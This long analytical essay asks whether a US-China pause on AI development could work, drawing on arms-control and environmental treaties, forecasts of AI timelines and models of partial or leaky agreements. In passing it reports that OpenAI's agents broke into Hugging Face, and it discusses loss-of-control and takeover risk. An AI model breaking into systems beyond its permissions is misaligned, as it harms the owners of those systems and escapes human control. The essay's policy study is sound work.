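The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and had no inspectors. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that it didn't need any. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies would notice a violation long before the ship was ready. For more than a decade the naval powers spent less on large warships than they otherwise would have.

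The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Countries with conscription could expand an army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Checking such limits would have taken intrusive inspections, which Britain refused because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen.

A large AI data centre resembles a battleship because it is conspicuous and slow to build. Research on better training methods is more like the aircraft industry of the 1930s, where peaceful and dangerous work looked much the same. Coe and Vaynman mention the crude alternative of banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have been much easier to check, but it would have badly damaged the civilian economy. Shutting down data centres would involve a similar sacrifice.

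The Cold War's nearest equivalent to an AI pause began in late 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume, but it didn't. The pause lasted nearly three years without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union then resumed testing in September 1961 after preparing in secret, so the pause ended on terms that suited the Soviet side.

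The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them with its own instruments. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections to tell small explosions from earthquakes. The Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. None of the three original parties has tested above ground since. But each superpower carried out more underground tests after the treaty than tests of all kinds before it.

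SALT I, the first agreement to limit the superpowers' long-range nuclear missiles, had a similar weakness. Talks on a freeze had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman argue that similar talks later succeeded because satellites had become good enough to count missile silos. The agreement capped launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries fitted more warheads. A cap on AI chips could fail in the same way, by moving the competition from computing power to algorithms. *Cold War to Code War*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, argues that SALT paved the way for real reductions, but those came decades later, and AI negotiators may not have that long.

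SALT I also included a treaty that limited defences against missiles. An effective shield would have let its owner attack without fearing retaliation, so the treaty is perhaps the closest precedent for two rivals giving up a bid for dominance. But both sides doubted that such a shield would work, which made it much easier to give up.

### Letting inspectors in

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a class of land-based missiles. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss, so inspectors had to visit sites in person. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections at their own sites either. The talks collapsed in 1983, the year President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

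Four years later he signed the treaty. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change mainly to a new inspection plan and a new view of the risks. American negotiators now asked for close monitoring of a single missile factory. A sensor at the exit would identify any banned missile without revealing technical details of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals resisted inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. American officials accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

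The network recorders and sealed computers that engineers propose for data centres follow the same principle as the factory sensor. The treaty also shows that the current state of relations can be a poor guide to future agreements, since a sceptic in 1983 would have had strong evidence that no such deal was possible. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can lead states that expect deception to take a calculated risk on an arms control agreement with intensive verification. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 fits this account well, but advocates of an AI agreement can't control when a new leader takes power.

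The INF Treaty required less of its parties than an AI pause would, because each side kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. It also didn't last. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that the treaties on conventional forces in Europe and on observation flights have also broken down, and that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of New START, a later nuclear treaty.

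The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that American governments are reluctant to call out violations because they want to protect the arms control process, and that they keep observing agreements long after their opponents have stopped. This is a partisan reading, but it is consistent with the INF Treaty, which the United States left five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it. Neither country gained a decisive advantage in those years. By most estimates, however, a hidden AI project would need less than five years to catch up with a paused frontier.

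Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, the others promised not to acquire any, and everyone could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the countries without nuclear weapons, under detailed arrangements it negotiates with each one.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit their spread, but American security guarantees and pressure on allies probably did too. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq was a member when it came close to building a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors missed much of its weapons programme because they were checking the sites it had declared.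 Inspectors looking for secret AI data centres would have the same problem.

The NPT is a poor guide to whether the United States and China would restrain themselves, because the superpowers designed it mainly to restrain others. It is a better guide to what might follow a US-China deal, when both would want to stop other countries from building what they had agreed not to build. Even then, the comparison has limits, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that critics of an IAEA for AI point to the agency's difficulties with enforcement, the speed of AI development and the importance of private companies.

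### A ban nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, before the negotiations finished, so the convention required it to give up little more. The Soviet Union signed and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like part of the civilian drug industry and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible.

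*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of security agreements for lessons about AI, concludes that the lack of formal verification in the Biological Weapons Convention permitted violations and undermined later efforts to strengthen the treaty. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat who later emigrated to the United States, said he had long assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured American facilities in 1991. If his colleagues shared that assumption, the lack of inspections both let the Soviet Union cheat and left its scientists with no way to learn that the United States wasn't cheating.

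Sceptics are right to cite this case against an AI agreement that relied on promises. It also supports Carlsmith's comparison with secret work on algorithms. It provides much less evidence about a verified limit on large data centres, since the convention included nothing of the kind.

### A plan that asked for everything at once

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. Williams (2005) calls the plan revolutionary but says it failed. The plan grew out of an earlier American report that, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, relied more on openness and Soviet cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

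The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first, with controls to follow. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped work on a bomb while the United States still had some. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

ControlAI concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when they would benefit from doing so. The order in which each side makes concessions seems at least as important. An American proposal for an AI pause would face this difficulty if it asked China to open its data centres and stop development while the United States held a lead. Each side would at least need to give something up at every stage.

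The plan also offers advocates some encouragement. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's study of the years 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. An extract in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* names two conditions that help: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics. However, the negotiators of 1946 had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities, and AI may cause no comparable harm before governments need to act. A proposal can also become official policy, as Baruch's did, without making a treaty any more likely.

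### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the advocates' clearest success. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) explains that success by comparing the treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. A treaty has to attract the countries that matter, get them to comply and require large changes in what they do. Achieving one or two of these is fairly easy. Nearly every country joined the 1992 climate convention, and all of them complied, because it didn't require anyone to cut emissions. Kyoto required modest cuts from some countries but couldn't punish those that missed their targets, and Canada was 30% above its target by 2005.

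The Montreal Protocol achieved all three by changing the incentives. It banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and from 1990 its fund paid poorer members' compliance costs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Members never had to carry out the threat to cut off trade because the threat was enough. India had planned to expand production of the chemicals but joined in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and the fund offered help, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

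The treaty was also easy to tighten. Members can bring forward the deadlines by a two-thirds vote, and these adjustments bind even the countries that voted against them (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*). Rich countries originally had to halve their use of the main chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by 1999, but adjustments changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996. An AI agreement would need a similar procedure to keep lowering its limit on computing power.

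DeSombre shows that cheap substitutes for CFCs did not already exist when countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, as sceptics often claim. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, stopped looking for new substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and started again only in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Companies developed substitutes because the treaty guaranteed that they would have customers. Competitively priced ones appeared for some uses in 1988, while many others cost five to ten times as much as the chemicals they replaced.

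The sceptics' objection still holds in a weaker form. Barrett calls the starting conditions unusually favourable because ozone loss harmed every country, the damage was large compared with the cost of preventing it, and the companies that made the old chemicals were best placed to sell the new ones. Uncontrollable superintelligence would also harm everyone. But for a government that wants AI in order to dominate its rivals, the only real substitute would be a superintelligence it could control, and a treaty can't create one just by guaranteeing a market for it.

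The protocol's method of enforcement would only partly work for AI. A coalition that controlled the supply of advanced chips could deny them to countries that stayed outside, much as the protocol's members threatened to deny trade. This threat might bring in smaller countries, but it would have less effect on China, which already lives with chip restrictions and whose agreement matters most. Offering to ease those restrictions might work better.

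Checking compliance was easier too, because scientists anywhere can measure CFCs in the air, whereas a secret training run leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in CFC emissions, which later work traced largely to eastern China.

### Restraint without a treaty

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The moratorium lasted about seven months and seems to have held. But it applied to a small community, funded largely by public grants, and briefly delayed work that nobody was yet selling. Even under these conditions, it didn't extend to Soviet weapons scientists, whose government was setting up Biopreparat at about the same time and later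 used genetic engineering to develop weapons.

Restraint on cloning humans and on editing the genes of embryos has lasted much longer. Grace notes that countries barely pursue these techniques, even though they have no explicit agreement and genetic improvements might make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Grace could add that China was enforcing a norm its rivals shared, without their asking it to.

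Governments' restraint on human genetic enhancement is not a good reason to expect restraint on AI. A government that genetically enhanced children would have to wait about twenty years for them to grow up before it gained an advantage, and many people find the idea repellent. AI can bring benefits within months, and most governments are encouraging people to use it.

Grace lists other technologies that she guesses are valuable but that caution has slowed:

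- medical research, including human trials of vaccines against strep A, which American regulators blocked from the 1970s to the 2000s although the disease kills 500,000 people a year;
- nuclear power, fracking and geoengineering;
- genetically modified food and gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population;
- new recreational drugs, and much research on human subjects;
- nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, although she wonders whether these are simply not useful.

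Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. Her best example is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. This is a good answer to anyone who says that every valuable technology is inevitable. But many of her examples show one country holding back while another goes ahead. France banned fracking while the United States expanded it, and China has built nuclear power stations while American construction has nearly stopped. The countries that held back lost some money. The sceptics' claim is about a race in which a country that falls behind might lose its independence, and most of Grace's examples don't test that.

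### Which cases to count

The cases that look most like AI involve technologies with both great military and great commercial value. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe how states want to limit costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. Battleships had no civilian use and CFCs had little military importance, which made both easier to limit. Aircraft between the wars had great value of both kinds, and governments reached no agreement to limit them. The Baruch Plan to control nuclear technology failed, and the NPT succeeded only by letting the leading powers keep their weapons.

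The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial exception, since it subjects a large civilian industry to inspections. But when countries signed it in 1993, the major powers already considered chemical weapons much less useful than their other arms.

People also remember successful treaties better than failed proposals, which biases any list of precedents. Coe and Vaynman call arms control exceedingly rare. They studied arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, and found only scattered agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements in over 50 years. In all other areas of arms control since the Second World War, it finds just two major ones, one of which, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, has since collapsed.

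Treaties have a mixed record once they exist. Barrett (2005), in *Environment and Statecraft*, argues that a few environmental treaties succeed but most hardly change what states do. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), a review of 224 studies, finds consistent success only for treaties on trade and finance. Enforcement was the only design feature under negotiators' control that seemed able to improve other kinds of treaty, including security treaties. This record supports sceptics who start from the assumption that an AI treaty is unlikely to work.

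Agreements between rivals are rare, which suggests a low starting estimate of the chance of one, but the details of a particular case can raise that estimate a lot. Gan cites earlier research suggesting that rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large and the players are few, and a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. SALT I and the INF Treaty each needed only two governments to agree. Agreements are rare partly because in some cases nobody wanted one enough to make the necessary concessions, so their rarity doesn't show how often rivals fail when both fear the same thing. Nuclear war is the main example of a shared fear on that scale, and most verified agreements concern nuclear weapons.

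### What is left of the sceptical premises

Past agreements weaken the argument's premise about distrust more than its other premises. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I and the INF Treaty while threatening each other with annihilation, and the INF Treaty let each side's inspectors into the other's military sites. But distrust can still wreck a deal that requires the weaker party to make itself vulnerable first, as the Baruch Plan shows. That danger remains with AI because the United States is ahead.

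Whether rivals can verify each other's compliance with a treaty depends on what it limits. The naval treaty, the test ban and SALT I suggest that they can, but only for things that are large or visible from a distance. The INF inspections suggest that they can also check some things that are neither. The Biological Weapons Convention gives no reason to think they can detect secret research, and Iraq's nuclear programme gives no reason to think they can find undeclared sites.

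The Montreal Protocol weakens the premise about incentives, because its members changed the incentives by treaty instead of waiting for them to improve. Asilomar, human cloning and Grace's list weaken the cruder belief that somebody always builds whatever is profitable. But in none of these cases did two rivals jointly give up a technology that both expected to work and to bring dominance, so the premise still holds for governments that see AI that way.

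China and France stayed outside both the NPT and the test ban for years, which weakens the idea that every important country must join at the outset. But these treaties don't show that an AI agreement could leave out China, which is now one of the two leading developers.

History weakens the premise about time less than it weakens the argument's other premises. Except for the naval treaty, every agreement in the table that took effect needed more than five years to do so.

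## Whether there is enough time

The sceptic's last premise is that the United States and China have much less than thirty years to work through their problems. With thirty years, they might manage it through incentives, inspections and trust. An agreement will be too late if it takes effect after AI has become so powerful that nobody can stop it. Before it can take effect, governments have to want it, negotiate and ratify it, and build the checks.

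### What forecasters expect

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has revised its timelines three times in 2026. In April, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly closer again in August.

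The change on 10 November was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

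In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), the institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The difference in definitions explains little of the gap between this date and the AI Futures Project's forecast, because the project's milestone, AI that automates all white-collar work, is at least roughly as demanding.

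The November forecast relies heavily on a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI was improving about twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by well-specified tests (Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)). 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research, which would mean that each model helps Anthropic build the next one sooner.

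Lifland and colleagues extended this trend in several ways to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive. A straight-line projection of AI's skill at choosing research directions gives July or September 2027, one based on employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and the group's full model, restricted to futures that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. But even the model's most aggressive version had previously given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November, and the forecasters haven't settled why it was wrong. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the 80% figure.

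In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looks at data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google and reaches a very different conclusion. He finds that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts imply. He uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable detail, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

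Forecasters' track records favour the shorter dates, at least modestly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to distrust a median of 2050, but 18 months of fast progress can't establish that the remaining obstacles will be overcome equally fast.

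Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. According to Mother Jones, most people in AI safety still expect extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

### Which forecasts support the sceptics

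The table uses four medians to show the chance that each milestone is still in the future one, three and seven years after the end of November 2026. The calculation assumes that the chance of arrival is the same each year and that Lifland's "2027" means late 2027. One year is the shortest estimate Harack and colleagues gave for building a full verification system, three years is a less hurried schedule, and seven is roughly the median time that past agreements took.

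| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Not yet after 1 year | After 3 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 50% | 13% | 1% |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | 65% | 27% | 5% |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | 82% | 56% | 26% |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050 | 97% | 92% | 81% |

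If the expert panel's forecast is right, the premise fails, because even a slow treaty would probably arrive first. If Lifland's November forecast is right, the premise holds for any agreement that takes three years, while one that takes a year has about an even chance of arriving in time. His April forecast gives a three-year agreement slightly better than even odds. Lifland's forecast changed this much within months, so someone who plans around a single date could soon be badly wrong. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would leave, or if it has no fallback should that arrival not happen in 2027.

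The deadline for an agreement is the last moment when a halt would still work, and none of these milestones matches it exactly. An automated coder might arrive well before the deadline, and a superhuman researcher would probably arrive much closer to it. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They add that China could probably steal the training recipe.

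Short timelines are a problem for alignment research too, as a participant points out in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), so they aren't enough to decide whether alignment research or international coordination should come first.

### How long an agreement takes

Drafting is usually a small part of the delay in reaching an international agreement. Most of the delay comes before governments will accept the same terms, as it did with the 1963 test ban.

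If engineers start building the checks only after ratification, the total time is the wait until both governments want a deal, plus the time to negotiate and ratify it, plus the time to build the checks. If they start now, they can build during the wait and the talks, so the total is either the building time or the wait and talks combined, whichever is longer. With a two-year wait, six months of talks and two years of engineering, starting after ratification takes four and a half years and starting now takes two and a half, which is one argument for preparing early.

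The time needed also depends on how many countries must sign at the start. The United States and China could sign first and then press others to join, without waiting for a universal treaty. They could also begin with a crude halt to large training runs and add finer rules later. In the online discussion of Hubinger's safety-compute proposal, one participant similarly described a treaty as one step in a process that can keep adapting.

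Political will remains the hardest part to forecast, but it depends partly on how fast AI advances. In September, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common and said international coordination must become a top priority for governments. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes him as evidence that a consensus is forming in the industry, but expects the international part to be a challenge. By late November, Christiano had called for a pause, and OpenAI had proposed a public measure of training progress that companies could use to pace development, according to *AI #196*.

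Advances that bring danger closer may also shorten the wait for an agreement by alarming governments. A sceptic who combines the fastest AI forecast with the slow politics of a calmer decade therefore probably overstates how far an agreement would lag behind AI. But advances that alarm AI researchers may not alarm governments. A commenter on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* thinks that good outcomes involving government depend on it reaching a point where it "gets scared and gets serious", and considers the present political situation unusually bad. A frightened government might also race harder to develop AI. And if the decisive advances happen inside a company that keeps the evidence secret, officials may not become frightened until it is too late.

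The time until dangerous AI arrives isn't fixed either. The November forecasts assume that nobody slows down on purpose. Lifland and colleagues would ideally like an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If the leading companies stopped for six months, governments would gain most of that time to negotiate, with the rest lost to any progress the companies' rivals made.

### Too late or too early

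The participant who had sorted governments and companies by game in the discussion of Hubinger's proposal also argued that a global pause would be badly timed whether or not AGI is close. If AGI is very close, he reasoned, enforcement problems would keep a pause from slowing progress enough for long-term plans to work. If it isn't, he said, people should wait because the case for a pause will be stronger later.

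The other main participant replied that a system close to AGI would probably need a lot of compute, and governments can plausibly regulate huge collections of chips. If AGI is further away, stopping early would avoid a desperate shortage of time later.

The first reply is fairly strong. Published estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that a secret project with 10% of the frontier's compute would need between seven months and 2.2 years to catch up if the frontier stopped advancing. If dangerous AI were a year away, a pause that held for even one year would double the time for safety work. The pause would have to rely on crude methods, such as switching off data centres, because better checks wouldn't be ready.

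The second reply is less decisive against the sceptic. He said he would support a strong pause immediately if one were available, but he feared that a weakly enforced one would push development underground and make a strong one harder to get. He preferred to slow capabilities work and build chip controls and monitoring while more powerful AI changed people's minds. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) raises the related worry that a premature pause could look pointless and leave people less willing to pause when it would help. One critic of that paper replied that this might have been true of a pause in 2023 but was unlikely in 2026.

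The sceptic also offered a formula. Suppose powerful AI is *x* years away at the current pace and confidence in aligning it is *y* years away. A policy multiplies the speed of capabilities progress by *c* and the speed of safety progress by *s*. Safety is ready first if

*x*/*c* > *y*/*s*, or equivalently *s*/*c* > *y*/*x*.

If *x* is 2 and *y* is 6, the speed of safety research relative to capabilities must more than triple. A pause that cut capabilities progress to a quarter without slowing safety research would pass this test, because it would allow eight years for research that needs six. If the pause also halved the speed of safety research, it would fail, because the research would then need twelve years. The sceptic expected a global moratorium to do badly on this test, because defectors would care more about capabilities than safety. But a pause could allow alignment research to continue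 at monitored sites. The sceptic said he would impose that kind of pause if he were dictator of the world, so he objected to the politics and enforcement of a pause but not to its goal.

Waiting for a better moment also requires recognising it when it comes. Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in a short time. Someone who decided in the summer that a pause was several years premature would have had only a few months before Lifland urgently called for one.

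### Pausing now or at human level

Some people who support a pause want it to begin when AI reaches human level. They argue that AI won't be catastrophically dangerous until after that point, and that human-level AI would help with safety research.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best case for waiting. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live and that safe superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If delay is also possible, the best plan in many of his scenarios is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over, but afterward they can test AGI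 itself and use its help. Bostrom expects safety research to progress very rapidly for the first weeks or months of the pause, then fast for about a year, and then more slowly.

These results depend on counting only the interests of people alive today, for whom each year of delay means more deaths from age and disease. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but notes that his 2003 paper, which did count them, found that very long delays could be justified if they reduced existential risk. In his view, competition also makes the date of AGI hard to change, but the pause after it is more open to choice, at least in some scenarios.

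In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) expects a pause at human-level AI to be harder to get than an earlier one. Human-level AI would be enormously profitable, so companies would lobby hard to continue. AI that could speed up safety work could also speed up capabilities work, and probably by more, since capabilities are easier to measure. Secret research would be harder to catch if a person in a garage could do what once took a team of specialists. AI that replaced human labour might also change society so much that earlier plans no longer applied. The main counterargument, which Dickens acknowledges, is that mass unemployment could turn the public against AI strongly enough to outweigh the profit motive.

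If only one pause is possible, its expected benefit is the chance of getting it multiplied by the risk it would remove. Suppose a pause when AI reaches human level would remove twice as much risk as one now, because of the rapid safety progress Bostrom expects. It would still be the worse choice if it were less than half as likely to happen. Bostrom argues mostly about the benefit and Dickens mostly about the chance, so both could be right. The political chance of a later pause is very uncertain. More profit and easier secret research would lower it, but job losses or a frightening accident could raise it.

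Dickens was adding to Grace's short case for pausing as soon as possible. Her 2022 essay describes a basic alternative to racing to build a safer machine first, which is to avoid building dangerous machines, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they are. Waiting to pause until AI reaches human level requires more confidence about where the danger starts. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before anyone had settled whether AI had reached human level.

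Supporters of waiting may also already be getting the help they want. In the comments on *AI risk timelines 10% chance by year X should be the headline*, one person was confident that AI could speed up some kinds of safety research at least tenfold while adding no more than 1% a year to existential risk. Another agreed this was feasible but thought it would require pausing at about the current level.

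Dickens notes that by the time governments are ready, "as soon as possible" may already mean "at human level". If AI Futures' November forecast is right, an agreement that took a year to reach would take effect around when AI could replace human AI researchers. In that case, supporters of an immediate pause and of a later one would both need to start negotiating now.

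## Whether a partial or leaky agreement is worth having

Any agreement that the United States and China reached within a year would almost certainly have gaps, but it could still reduce some of the risk. It might limit training runs but not research, or bind only those two countries, and some cheating would probably go unnoticed. Sceptics often count such an agreement as a failure because they have a complete and lasting halt in mind. In the online discussion of Hubinger's safety-compute proposal, the main sceptic took "stopping research" to mean all AI research, including safety work. A halt that broad would be the hardest agreement to get.

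### From a hotline to a halt

| Agreement | What each side must trust or check | Risk it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | That warnings are honest | Mistaking an accident for an attack |
| Shared testing methods | That the tests don't help a rival build dangerous systems | Releasing a model whose dangers nobody looked for |
| Agreed red lines | Anything from public models to secret research, depending on the line | Particular uses, such as AI launching nuclear weapons |
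| Matched slowdown | How the other side's developers use their compute | Models improving faster than safety research |
| Verified pause | Chip counts, activity at declared sites, hidden sites | The race itself, for a limited time |
| Global halt | All of this in nearly every country, plus research | Loss of control, for as long as the halt lasts |

Incident notification, which the United States and China have already agreed to in outline, needs little trust because a government loses little if the other side stays silent. Sharing tests is somewhat riskier, since a good test of whether a model can break into computers is also a partial guide to training one to do it. Neither measure would slow AI development in either country. But if both governments ran the same test and got the same alarming result, they would be more likely to see their race as a stag hunt, in which each side does best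 by cooperating as long as the other does too.

Some red lines are much easier to verify than others. Outsiders could check compliance with a ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons by testing the released models. Checking a ban on letting AI train its successor without human supervision would require inspectors or whistleblowers inside the developers.

A matched slowdown sounds easier than a pause, but it may be harder to check. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines four proposals from the AI Futures Project and what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each:

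- a pause in which all compute serves customers, where the regulator must confirm that no compute trains or improves models;
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, where the regulator must know how companies classify their work;
- a nine-month lag on the models that companies use for AI research, where the regulator must know which model the researchers are using;
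- a cap on the risk of catastrophe, such as 1% per company per month, where outside assessors must judge the risk itself.

The proposals are meant for a government regulating its own companies. A foreign rival would find compliance with the pause easiest to check and compliance with the risk cap hardest, so a milder limit doesn't always need less inspection.

Gan also estimates what a modest slowdown could achieve. In the paper's scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The chance that humans permanently lose control is 75%. The regulator allows 12 months of delay because a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that halted. Keeping the risk to about 1% a month requires safety research to halve the risk 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, that takes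 at least 17.2 of the 30 months available, so the plan can work only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. One policy that requires productivity slightly above that minimum cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%.

These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. But they show why a rival's cooperation matters. If the rival also slowed down, the regulator could allow 24 months of delay, and the minimum productivity would fall from 57% to 41% of the assumed level.

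### When a weak pause does harm

The sceptic in the Hubinger discussion feared a world where AI development was nominally illegal but the American and Chinese governments ran well-funded secret programmes. He thought this would be much worse than Hubinger's proposal and probably worse than no agreement. The other main participant compared a ban on AI research to the bans on human cloning. Someone could clone people in secret, but it is difficult, and there is probably less cloning than there would be without the bans. He found it very hard to believe that banning AI research would be worse than letting rich companies work at full speed. But cloning offers no military advantage, so governments have much less reason to fund it secretly.

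An opponent of pauses made a fuller case when GPT-4 was the leading model. The opponent assumed that a realistic pause would cover only some countries and would not cover chips. The least cautious researchers would join laboratories in countries outside the pause, perhaps remotely, and illegal laboratories inside it would rent computers abroad. Safety researchers who obeyed the rules would have to test their ideas on old models. The opponent thought safety research had achieved little before GPT-3, when it had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so lifting it suddenly could cause a dangerous jump in capability.

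The size of that jump depends on how long the pause lasts and what it covers. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as the opponent assumed, it grows sixteenfold in ten years but only 2.3-fold in three. The bigger danger is that companies would keep buying chips. If their compute doubled every six months, they would have 64 times as much after three years. An agreement that limits the stock of chips would avoid most of this increase.

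How much a pause would harm safety research depends on what it allows. A pause today would leave researchers with far better models to study than a pause at the GPT-4 stage would have. But in a discussion of MIRI's proposed halt, one critic objected that alignment research needs capable AI assistants, compute and money as well as time. Another participant expected that researchers could apply to the international body for more compute. A pause that gave them no way to get it could easily waste much of the time it gained.

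The two sides' claims can be compared with a little algebra. Let *r*₀ be the risk of catastrophe without a pause, *r*ₚ the risk if the pause holds, and *r*ₕ the risk if a hidden project builds superintelligence first. The pause reduces the overall risk if the chance of a hidden project getting there first is below

*h*\* = (*r*₀ − *r*ₚ) / (*r*ₕ − *r*ₚ).

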